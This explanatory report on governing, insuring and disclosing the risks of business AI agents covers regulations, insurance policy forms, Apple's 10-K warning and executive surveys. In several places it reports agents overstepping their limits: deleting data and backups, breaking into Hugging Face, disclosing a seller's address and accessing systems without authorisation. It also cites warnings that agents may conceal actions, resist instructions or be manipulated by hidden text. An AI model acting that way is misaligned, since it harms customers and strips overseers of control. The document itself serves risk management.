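The American Banker piece ends with the question of whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. Banking law in Britain and Australia already requires banks to have named individuals accountable for major areas of their business.

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, regulators can penalise a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Since May 2024, the Bank of England's model risk principles have asked banks that set capital using their own models to make one such manager responsible for model risk overall. The principles have no exclusion for generative AI like the one in the American guidance's footnote. Under Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024, banks register their accountable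 executives with the regulators, and executives who breach their duties can lose deferred pay. Neither regime requires a separate executive for AI. A named executive is useful only if he or she knows about the bank's AI agents and can stop them, so the bank should give that person the inventory and a tested way to switch each agent off.

Singapore has written guidance for agents. In January 2026, its government published a voluntary framework recommending that companies limit an agent's access before deploying it, keep people meaningfully accountable, and monitor the agent afterwards. The Monetary Authority of Singapore had proposed guidelines for financial firms in November 2025 that cover generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, firms would keep an inventory and rank its entries by materiality, much as they do for older models under the American guidance. This suggests that a supervisor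 can extend those two steps to agents before settling how to validate them.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it is law and carries fines. A company that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Assessing individuals' creditworthiness counts as high-risk, but detecting fraud does not. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

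The Act classifies a system mainly by its use, so a bank that replaced a statistical credit score with a language model would still be covered. The change could even add to the bank's duties, because a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can legally become its provider, and providers have heavier obligations than deployers. The high-risk rules probably would not cover the wholesaler's invoice agent, since paying suppliers is not a listed use. The wholesaler has no banking supervisor either, so nobody is likely to ask about the agent until something goes wrong.

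### Frameworks and certificates

A company without a supervisor can use the AI Risk Management Framework, which is free and voluntary, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" is the most useful addition for the wholesaler, because it means working out where the agent will operate and whom it could harm before measuring anything. A 2024 supplement lists risks particular to generative AI. The framework does not set a pass mark, so two companies can follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

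ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and regular reviews. An outside auditor can certify that a company has such a system and follows it. Certification is useful evidence about a supplier, because a supplier with no process for recording model changes is unlikely to tell its customers about them.

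The certificate covers the organisation's procedures, not the behaviour of its agents. It may apply to only one division or product, so a buyer should ask for its stated scope. A certified vendor could still sell the wholesaler an agent that changes bank details without a clerk's approval, and the wholesaler would find this out only by testing the agent.

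## Insurers exclude and price AI losses: the policy forms of 2026

Testing an agent and limiting its access still leaves some risk. A company can bear that risk itself or pay an insurer to take part of it. Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Insurers are now adding terms about it, some to exclude AI losses and others to charge for covering them.

### Covered by silence

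Four kinds of policy matter most here. General liability insurance covers claims that a company injured somebody, damaged their property, or harmed them in certain other ways, such as defamation. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers claims that the company's services or advice were faulty. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims about how its leaders ran it. Cyber insurance covers events such as computer break-ins, including some of the company's own costs.

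These policies usually cover a broad kind of harm and then list exceptions. Suppose the AI assistant on the wholesaler's website gives a builder the wrong load limit for a beam, and the beam falls on somebody. If the general liability policy would have covered the same mistake by a sales clerk, it would probably cover this one, because nothing in it excludes AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover.

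Insurers dislike silent cover because they never charged for it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit cover. According to National Law Review, insurers once had the same problem with computer attacks and responded by excluding them from ordinary policies and selling cyber insurance separately.

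### What the new forms remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that much of the American market uses. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO introduced in January 2026.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes when generative AI is involved |
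|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The wholesaler would lose its cover for the falling beam if its policy included CG 40 47. If the policy included CG 40 48 instead, the wholesaler would keep that cover but would not be covered for a claim that the assistant had disparaged a rival's cement.

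CG 40 48, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", including code. This definition probably includes an agent that writes commands. ISO confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for agents, according to CSIS.

The form excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI, even if AI is not the only cause. If a clerk copied the wrong load limit from a chatbot into a letter, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied. The wholesaler could reply that such a broad definition is ambiguous, and courts read ambiguous terms against the insurer.

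The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by any person or entity, so a supplier's use of AI could trigger it, as could a false allegation of use. If shareholders sued the wholesaler's directors over a payroll leak and mentioned that the payroll bureau used an AI agent, the insurer might refuse the whole claim.

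### Forms, filings and policies in force

American insurers generally file new wording with state regulators before using it in ordinary business policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. A few dozen insurers could account for that many filings, since 60 insurers filing one form each in 40 states would produce 2,400. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 and, citing The Information, that regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April.

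Insurers don't necessarily use the AI exclusions they have permission to use. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher writes in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is "beginning to appear" on policies, and Bloomberg Law still described a "limited rollout" in November. The co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately.

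CSIS also reproduces a grid that sets 14 AI risks against eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "excluded". But the grid dates from October 2025, before the ISO forms took effect. Many of the gaps probably exist because each type of policy covers only certain kinds of loss, whether or not AI is involved.

A company can easily overlook a new exclusion at renewal. ISO filed its AI forms together with exclusions for assault and human trafficking (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also reduce cover by revising definitions, without adding a labelled AI exclusion. The company should ask its broker to compare the old and new wording, not just list the AI exclusions.

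### Why cyber insurers moved the other way

Leading cyber insurers now state that they cover certain AI losses. Their policies treat a security failure caused by AI like any other and cover payments made on deepfaked instructions, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. In April, the insurer Cowbell (2026) launched a cyber policy that explicitly covers AI incidents, with limits of up to $10 million, for American companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion.

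Cyber insurers had good reason to cover attacks that use AI. They already paid for unauthorised access whoever or whatever was behind it. Attackers increasingly use AI, so an insurer that excluded those attacks would soon cover few attacks. Stewarts, a British law firm that handles insurance disputes, expects in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that brokers and customers will fiercely resist such exclusions for this reason.

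Cyber policies may not cover harm done by a company's own AI agent, because they are usually written for intrusions. PocketOS's agent used a valid token, so there may have been no unauthorised access of the kind these policies describe. Some policies also cover "system failure", which can include breakdowns without an attack, but the definition may not include software that worked normally and carried out a harmful command. CSIS notes that security chiefs were advised after the Hugging Face attack to check how their policies define "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

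### Two losses and four policies

The table applies typical wording to the PocketOS deletion and the Hugging Face break-in. It does not describe the two companies' actual policies.

| Policy | PocketOS's own agent deletes customers' bookings | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (Hugging Face's policies) |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Probably nothing, because insurers have largely removed data losses from these policies | Probably nothing, for the same reason |
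| Cyber | Uncertain without an intruder; system-failure cover may pay to restore data | Probably pays for investigation, restoring data and lost income |
| Professional (E&O) | May pay customers' claims that the service failed, but not PocketOS's own costs | May pay if customers claim that Hugging Face failed to protect them |
| Directors' (D&O) | Pays only if somebody makes a claim over how the company was run | Pays only if somebody makes a claim over how the company was run |

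The ISO exclusions would make little difference to either event, since general liability insurance would probably not have paid anyway. They matter more for injuries, damaged goods and defamation. A Berkley-style exclusion could remove both the E&O and the D&O cover.

OpenAI, as the operator, would find it harder than Hugging Face to get insurance cover. An operator's cyber policy does not automatically cover attacks on other companies. Its E&O policy generally requires a wrongful act, so the claimant would have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the attack. Insurers also exclude deliberate acts. Stewarts argues that an agent's apparently deliberate attack should not count as a deliberate act by the company, because intent is a state of the human mind, but no established case law settles the point.

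The cause of a loss can also determine which policy pays, as with the wholesaler's £38,000 payment to the wrong account. If a fraudster had hidden instructions in an invoice, the wholesaler might claim under its payment fraud cover, unless the wording requires a person to have been deceived. If the agent had mixed up two suppliers or knowingly bypassed the rule about bank details, there would be no fraud to claim for, and the wholesaler might have no policy that covered the loss. A log that records only "AI error" would not help the wholesaler make a claim.

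### Limits within the limit

Even when a policy covers an AI loss, it may pay much less than its overall limit because of a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. A company with a $2 million AI loss would have to cover the other $1.5 million itself. The insurer QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only up to 2.5% of the policy limit, which would be $125,000 on a $5 million policy.

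The payout also depends on how the insurer counts events. Suppose an agent damages the records of 40 customers at a cost of $30,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. For each event, the company pays the first $25,000 (the deductible) and the insurer then pays up to $500,000, with no annual limit that would reduce the total. The insurer pays $500,000 if it counts the damage as one event, but only $5,000 per customer, or $200,000, if it counts 40. With a $10,000 deductible, 40 events would instead pay $800,000, more than the $500,000 for one event. Before buying the policy, the company should agree with the insurer on whether repeated actions by one agent count as one event.

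### When one fault affects a thousand customers

An insurer can afford to pay large claims because most of its customers have no claim in a given year. This works less well if many customers depend on the same AI model. If 1,000 insured companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, their expected total loss is $10 million a year (1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million).

If the losses are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million, so the insurer pays between about $7 million and $13 million in most years. If all the losses come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99% of years and $1 billion in the other 1%. The expected total is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is almost $100 million.

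To be 99.5% sure of paying every claim, the insurer needs about $19 million if losses are independent and the full $1 billion if they are shared. Premiums provide part of this money and investors the rest. If investors want a return of 10% a year and there are no other costs, the premium is about $10,800 per company for independent losses and $100,000 for shared ones. Few companies would pay $100,000 a year to insure against an expected loss of $10,000.

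A real fault would rarely affect every customer, because companies give their agents different permissions and have different safeguards. A model that began deleting databases would do much less harm to a company with an approval gate and separate backups. But even if only a tenth of each company's 1% risk came from a shared fault, the standard deviation would still be about $32 million, ten times the figure for independent risks. Signing up more customers who use the same model would not diversify away that shared risk.

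Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but can't afford a provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The danger also depends on the size of each loss. At $1 million each, 10,000 losses would cost $10 billion, but at $50,000 each they would cost $500 million, an amount he considered manageable as a single loss.

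Some insurers exclude widespread events. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but not those that could affect many customers at once. Under those terms, the wholesaler could be covered if its own agent went wrong, but not if a faulty update disrupted thousands of companies. CSIS wants the US government to pay part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. It concedes that AI would be harder to handle than a nuclear accident, where officials know which plant failed, because a model fault could appear in thousands of businesses that share no regulator.

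### Policies written for AI

Several insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. The insurer and customer agree on a minimum level of performance, and the policy pays if the system falls below it. For example, they might agree that an invoice agent should match 98% of invoices correctly. A shortfall is easier to prove than a wrongful act, but a single disastrous payment could leave average accuracy above the agreed level.

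Armilla AI (2026), which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers limits of up to $25 million. Its policy covers claims arising from an AI agent's wrong decisions, improper use of tools or failure to refer a problem to a person, and includes an independent assessment of the customer's system. According to CSIS, AIUC offers up to $50 million.

From 1 January 2027, Cowbell plans to sell small and medium-sized American businesses a policy that covers their own losses as well as claims by others. The policy defines an "AI Incident" to include an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval or failing to stay within established controls, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*. The definition also includes manipulation and model drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. National Law Review adds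 that the policy may pay for misdirected transactions and runaway AI usage charges.

This wording fits out-of-scope actions much better than ordinary cyber wording. But a company can show that an agent exceeded its scope only if it has recorded that scope. The rule that PocketOS's agent quoted, read literally, did not cover the deletion. A list of the agent's permissions and required approvals would be better evidence of its scope.

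Cowbell will sell the policy through wholesale brokers on a "non-admitted" basis. State regulators don't approve the wording of such policies in the usual way, so the insurer can change it faster. But state guarantee funds generally don't pay claims if the insurer fails, so a buyer should check the insurer's financial strength as well as the wording.

Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. If the provider replaces its model every 13 weeks, a one-year policy for the current version could be out of date after three months. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which might rule out almost any agent running on a large language model. The wholesaler would need wording that covers successor models automatically, or at least gives it a few weeks after each change to notify the insurer.

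Insurance is also a poor substitute for a cheap control such as separate backups. With those backups, the software company in the earlier example would lose only $50,000 in a deletion. It could pay that itself, and a policy with a $50,000 deductible would pay nothing. The company would do better to spend its premium on coverage for claims by other people and for payments it cannot reverse.

### Whether good controls lower the premium

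An underwriter, the person who decides whether to insure a company and on what terms, first needs to know how the company uses AI. CSIS reports that companies must now answer a set list of questions about AI governance to get cover from underwriters at Beazley. Infosecurity Magazine suggests having a usage policy, a list of AI tools and risk assessments ready. The wholesaler would benefit most from adding its agent's permissions, approval gates and latest test results.

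The answers have to be accurate. If a company says that a person approves every change of bank details, but staff have switched off that approval step, the insurer may try to cancel the policy after a loss. Whoever completes the form should check the answers with the AI agent's business owner, and the company should tell its broker if any of them change.

Better controls may help a company get cover, but there is little evidence that they reduce the price. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market and found that their answers mostly reflected opinion, because insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI. Later that year, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged that generative AI failed three of nine tests of insurability. CSIS considers the most fundamental problem to be that insurers have poor information about their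 customers.

More claims data would help insurers judge whether controls work, but only slowly. If good controls halve the chance of a claim from 1% to 0.5% a year, an insurer would need about 4,700 company-years of data from companies with the controls, and as many from companies without them, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 customers in each group, that would take more than nine years, and the customers would have changed AI models many times. An insurer that tests controls directly could offer a discount sooner, though it would be relying more on the tests than on its claims record.

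Cyber insurance is not an encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research CSIS cites, concluded that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on customers' security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Kalinich is more optimistic and told a Senate subcommittee that underwriting standards change how companies behave. Both views can be true, since requiring backups may improve security even if insurers charge the same premium whether the backups are well tested or neglected.

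### What the provider will pay

A company may also try to recover its loss from the provider. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and CSIS says other model providers offer comparable terms. If the wholesaler's software vendor used the same limit and charged £2,500 a month, the wholesaler could recover at most £5,000 of the £38,000 loss if it came after two months, and at most £30,000 if it came after a full year.

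The cap does not bind people outside the contract. If the person injured by the beam won £500,000 from the wholesaler, the wholesaler could recover no more than £30,000 from its vendor. The wholesaler's liability insurance would have to pay the rest, and the AI exclusions could remove that cover. Large companies have more bargaining power, but CSIS reports that they too accept terms from AI providers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

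Intellectual property is an important exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google indemnify customers, meaning they promise to pay certain claims on a customer's behalf, if somebody alleges that a model's output infringes their intellectual property rights. These indemnities don't cover injuries, discrimination, defamation, fraud or an agent's unauthorised actions, so a provider that says it "indemnifies customers" may not cover any of the risks an invoice agent creates.

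Customers may try to get around a liability cap. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to buy ten chairs at $100 each but buys one chair 1,000 times. The company spends $100,000 instead of $1,000 and might claim gross negligence, which some contracts exempt from the cap. The provider would probably reply that the company should have set a spending limit.

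Mayer Brown also expects disputes over updates that make an agent slower or less accurate. Even if the contract doesn't mention updates, a customer might argue that the provider broke its duty of good faith and fair dealing, which American law implies in contracts. The customer would first have to prove that the agent got worse. Regression tests are the best evidence, if the customer kept the earlier results and the model's version number.

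A contract can simplify disputes over model updates by setting a minimum score on agreed tests and letting the customer return to the previous version, or leave with a refund, if an update falls below it. These terms could accompany the notice and exit terms that protect a customer when a model is withdrawn. The contract should also specify who pays if hidden text in a document manipulates the agent, because the provider can blame the permissions the customer granted and the customer can blame the model.

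The wholesaler should also ask for proof of its vendor's E&O insurance and check that the policy has no AI exclusion. That cover may help pay a claim, but it does not normally raise the liability cap in the contract. Even an uncapped promise would not be worth much if too many customers claimed at once. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Divided among 10,000 customers, that would be $30,000 each, and OpenAI would have to pay anything more from its own funds.

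## What a company tells its board and investors: Apple's annual report, November 2026

A company may have to tell its shareholders about AI risks that its insurance doesn't cover. Publicly traded American companies file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its "Risk Factors" section lists what could seriously hurt the business. On 3 November 2026, Apple filed its 10-K for the year that ended on 26 September, with a new warning about AI agents.

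### What Apple warned about

The warning covers both Apple's own agents and other companies'. *Apple warns rogue AI agents could 'conceal' and 'manipulate,' causing unintended consequences* (Herrera, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that agents may act without authorisation, including by "exceeding permissions, defying directions or resisting instructions", and may conceal what they have done. *Apple Warns AI Agents Could Exceed Permissions and Trigger Hard-to-Reverse Actions* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that agents may get around security measures and that malicious inputs may change their behaviour. These warnings cover error, manipulation and overstepping, the three explanations for the wholesaler's £38,000 payment.

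*Apple reconoce riesgos de que la IA actúe sin autorización* (2026), from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, explains why Apple finds agents hard to predict, control, test and audit. Many agents are non-deterministic, so the same request can produce different results. Errors can also build up over a task. For example, an agent that matches an invoice to the wrong supplier in its first step may pay that supplier in its fourth. Apple says that transactions and data deletions may be impossible to reverse.

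Apple also concedes that it may have limited ability to supervise other companies' agents, and that its own policies may not keep up with the technology or detect misuse in time. Customers install these agents on their Macs and decide what the agents can see. In October, Meta's Muse agent told a buyer where a seller lived and arranged for the buyer to collect the item, both without the seller's knowledge, according to an Associated Press report cited by EconoTimes. Meta attributed the disclosure to permissions the seller had granted. A similar agent on a Mac could read the owner's files, mail and messages if the owner had given it full disk access.

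Apple describes possible failures but reports no incident involving its own agents. Press accounts differ on what it said about lawsuits. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *苹果警告AI智能体风险* (2026), relaying CNBC, presents litigation as a possible result of agents' actions. EconoTimes' *Apple Lists Legal Liability Among AI Risks, Warns Agents May Act Without* (2026) points out that Apple lists legal liability separately, as a possible consequence of AI problems in general.

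### Earlier filings and other companies

Apple's 2026 AI warning is about actions, while its 2024 warning was about content. The Irish Times' *Apple warns investors future products may never be as profitable as iPhone* (2024) reported that the company had added safety risks from new AI features to its annual report. EMARKETER's *Apple’s AI strategy could fall short of iPhone success* describes the danger as exposing users to harmful or inaccurate material. 凤凰网 describes the 2026 warning as an addition to this year's filing. Companies repeat many risk factors from year to year, so an addition is usually more informative than the rest of the text.

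Alphabet, Google's parent company, was blunter. Herrera reports that it told investors it had already seen agents act outside their intended scope during tests, and that such behaviour could lead to "severe or catastrophic security and societal incidents". In the prospectus for its share sale, made public in October, Anthropic lists cases in which its models got into real systems without authorisation. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Investors can compare that estimate with next year's, which they can't do with a statement that agents "may" misbehave.

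Google builds some of the most capable models and had an incident to report, which it traced to a misconfigured test. The difference in tone therefore does not show that Alphabet's agents are more dangerous than Apple's.

### When a risk is material

In its rules, the SEC asks companies to disclose the material risks of investing in them and discourages listing risks that would apply to any business. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how large its effect on the company would be.

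Suppose a listed company makes $50 million a year in profit. Its customer-service agent has a 50% chance each year of paying out $100,000 in mistaken refunds, an expected loss of $50,000, or 0.1% of profit. Another agent has a 1% chance of leaking every customer's records, which would cost $200 million. The expected loss is $2 million, or 4% of profit. The leak is much more likely to be material even though it has a much lower chance of happening, especially since a $200 million loss could bankrupt the company.

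In practice, nobody knows the exact chance of a leak. If the company can only narrow it to between 0.1% and 5%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $200,000 to $10 million, or 0.4% to 20% of profit. Its lawyers will probably include the risk anyway, because a missing warning could become the basis of a lawsuit, while an unnecessary one only adds a paragraph to the report.

### Why a warning is weak evidence

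If a company's share price falls and investors sue, claiming that it hid a risk, the company can point to its published warning. A 1995 American law also protects certain forward-looking statements accompanied by "meaningful" cautionary statements. Vague warnings are less likely to qualify, so the detail in Apple's text may help its legal defence as much as it helps the reader. Apple has reason to care, because South Korea's National Pension Service is suing the company, its former chief executive Tim Cook and four others in a *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws*.

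A warning can also expose a company to a lawsuit if it describes something as possible after it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court revived part of a suit against Alphabet. The company had discovered a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network, but its later quarterly reports said its risk factors had not changed. The ruling gives Alphabet a legal reason to mention what it has seen in tests.

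Apple's warning is therefore reasonable evidence that the company considers these failures plausible, but it doesn't cover how many agents Apple runs, what they can access or how Apple tests them. A company that blocks unapproved payments could publish the same paragraph as one that relies on written instructions. The share price is not informative either. Apple's shares fell about 2% that day, but Herrera attributes the fall to profit margins and slower growth in services.

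Changes to products are better evidence. On 2 October, Apple told developers that new Mac controls would require users to take a deliberate step before giving an application full access to the disk. Apple gave no release date and did not explain how the controls would work, according to EconoTimes. John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, told investors that users must understand what access they are granting. The added step will help only if users stop to think, and people who see many such requests often don't.

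In a 10-K, companies warn about cyber-attacks and, under rules adopted in 2023, must also describe how they manage cyber risk and how their board oversees it. In Apple's *Form 10-K* (2025), that description is less than a page long, compared with about twelve pages of risk factors. The 10-K form had no equivalent item for AI, so a company could warn about its agents without describing any control over them.

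### How many companies mention loss of control

The Conference Board, a business research group, counted AI warnings in the filings of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. EIN Presswire's *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* reports that 72% of the companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Some of them had begun to rely on AI, but others may have added a warning because their competitors had one.

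Few of these warnings concerned loss of control. The most common warning was about damage to reputation, which 38% of companies disclosed as a risk. The Conference Board sorted those disclosures by cause.

| Cause of the damage to reputation | Companies, 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI projects that disappoint or go badly | 45 |
| Mistakes by AI that deals with customers | 42 |
| Mishandled personal data | 24 |
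| Weak business performance | 13 |
| Invented or inaccurate output | 11 |
| Biased results | 7 |
| Unspecified | 13 |
| Other | 36 |

None of the named causes is an agent that exceeds its authority. The Conference Board described agents as "largely absent from current filings" and expected them to become a major risk to reputation. The risk closest to loss of control was accidents with self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial robots.

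Another 20% of companies disclosed cyber risks linked to AI. Forty of them warned in general terms that AI makes attacks worse, and 18 were concerned about suppliers. More than a quarter of the S&P 500 didn't mention AI at all. The Conference Board suggests that some of these companies have little exposure to AI, some cover it under broader headings, and some use it more than their filings indicate. These filings all predate the attack on Hugging Face, so the 2026 figures for agents are probably higher.

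### What the board should ask for

Directors who have approved a public warning about a risk will find it hard to argue later that they weren't told about it. Their insurance may also exclude claims that involve AI. Directors can use the warning as a list of questions for management. The left column below summarises Apple's warnings, and the right column lists what a board could request.

| Warning | What the board could ask for |
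|---|---|
| Agents act without instructions or against them | The number of out-of-scope actions last quarter, including attempts that a control blocked |
| Agents get around security measures | The latest results from people who tried to make the agents do so |
| Errors build up and cannot be reversed | A list of irreversible actions that agents can take, and the date staff last restored data from a backup |
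| Other companies' agents are hard to supervise | The suppliers that use agents on the company's data, and which of them have promised to report incidents |
| Policies fall behind the technology | The number of days an agent ran on a new model before staff finished testing it |

A director does not need to understand language models to use these answers. If management cannot list the irreversible actions, the board learns something more useful than it would from another general warning.

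### Turning risk appetite into a limit

A statement of risk appetite is usable if it covers a specific action, such as "no agent may make an irreversible payment or deletion without a person's consent". Many boards would approve "we have a low appetite for risk from autonomous AI", but nobody in the wholesaler's accounts department could apply it, because they couldn't tell from it what the invoice agent may do.

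Managers then have to define the terms. They might call a payment irreversible once the money leaves the bank, and a deletion irreversible if the company has no copy beyond the agent's reach. By that definition, the agent at PocketOS would have needed consent, because the volume it deleted also held the backups.

Taken literally, the rule would require a clerk to approve every invoice, so the board could let the agent pay existing suppliers up to £500 at a time without approval. But 60 such payments in one night could come to £30,000, so the agent also needs a daily limit, say £10,000. If nobody checks the account between Friday evening and Monday morning, the agent could still misdirect three days' worth, or £30,000. A board that will accept a loss of at most £20,000 from one event would have to cut the daily limit to about £6,600 at weekends or have somebody check sooner.

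Market Business News makes a similar point with the example of a purchasing agent. Letting the agent place orders is a separate decision from letting it read a supplier's catalogue, and it requires spending limits, records and a way to interrupt mistakes. The board should decide which kinds of harm it won't accept, and managers can set the spending limits and build them into the payment system.

The board also needs to know when the agent is testing the limit. Suppose the payment system normally blocks two of the agent's attempts to exceed it each month. If attempts are independent, six or more in one month would happen by chance about once in five years. The board could require managers to pause the agent after the sixth blocked attempt in a month and report it without waiting for the quarterly meeting. It should also name the person who can approve exceptions and give each exception an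 expiry date, because temporary permissions tend to be left in place.

### What executives told IBM

In a survey IBM commissioned from the research firm Censuswide, 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year, Market Business News reports. Of those organisations, 40%, or about 32% of the whole sample, had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives from 14 to 24 September 2026, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

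IBM sells AI technology and consulting, so it benefits if executives worry about governance. It defines an incident broadly, to include agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions and security breaches. The survey also combines boards with senior leadership, so an incident might count even if it went no further than the head of technology. The sample is large enough that random sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points either way, but a large sample doesn't correct for a broad definition or for executives who misremember.

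Leaders hear about more incidents when staff report problems promptly than when staff hide them, so a high figure isn't necessarily bad news. The 40% is also hard to judge because an incident may not call for a policy change. If an agent finds a powerful token in an old file, the right response may be to cancel the token and search for others, and the policy may already prohibit such tokens. A board that hears about an incident should therefore ask which permission, test or backup changed afterwards, even if the policy stayed the same.

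The survey's answers about agents suggest that some organisations are giving agents authority faster than they are preparing for it. Three-quarters of the executives expected agents to be making some decisions on their own by 2027, but only 37% said they had designed their governance to keep pace as they added agents.

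## What companies changed after the incidents: the surveys of 2026

Few companies publish how they control their AI agents, so most of the evidence about what they changed in 2026 comes from surveys. Firms that sell AI or security products paid for many of these surveys, few of which repeated a question. VentureBeat, a technology news site, repeated one question in July and August, and the answers suggest that companies became more cautious.

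### Fewer changes without human review

VentureBeat asked companies whether they let AI agents put code or system changes into live use based on automated tests alone, without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among companies that deploy autonomous agents, 75% already allowed some such changes in July or were building systems to allow them within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

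The August wave had 140 respondents, and 16% of their companies had no autonomous agents, so the 56% rests on about 118 people. With a round 100 in each wave, the 95% margin of error on the 19-point fall would be

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 100) ≈ 0.13

The true fall would then lie between about 6 and 32 points. Even with only 50 respondents in July, the range would exclude zero.

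The formula accounts only for chance variation, and the two waves surveyed separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. August's larger share of people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%) doesn't explain the fall, because these buyers were more willing than other respondents in both months, and their own figure dropped from 88% to 61%. But the groups probably differed in other ways too, because use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the waves, and companies rarely change tools that fast.

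OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the August respondents could have been reacting to that, though Plumb notes that the data do not establish a cause. Companies also had their own failures to react to. Among those that test agents before release, 61% said that in the previous year an agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of a customer.

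Companies may also have been unusually trusting in July. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* describes a sharp rise in trust in automated tests from June to July. Machine Learning Times reposted results from an earlier wave, in which two-thirds of companies allowed unreviewed changes or were working toward them. *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered*, a copy of a VentureBeat article, splits these into 34% that already allowed such changes and 33% that were preparing to. In August, the figures were 32% and 24%. If both waves counted the same kind of company, the share allowing unreviewed changes hardly changed, and most of the decline was in the share preparing to allow them.

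Other surveys from the following months gave mixed results. On 6 August, Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reported that 59.5% of 200 business leaders already ran agents autonomously in live systems. Caylent sells cloud services, and its 98% includes anyone who could name conditions for letting agents run production, however strict. In October, Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reported that 77% of companies hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval. Neither figure shows whether caution was growing, because neither survey had an earlier wave for comparison.

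### Why the counts of out-of-scope actions differ

Three surveys from the summer of 2026 asked whether an agent had done something it should not have. Their headline figures were 65%, 49.8% and 31%.

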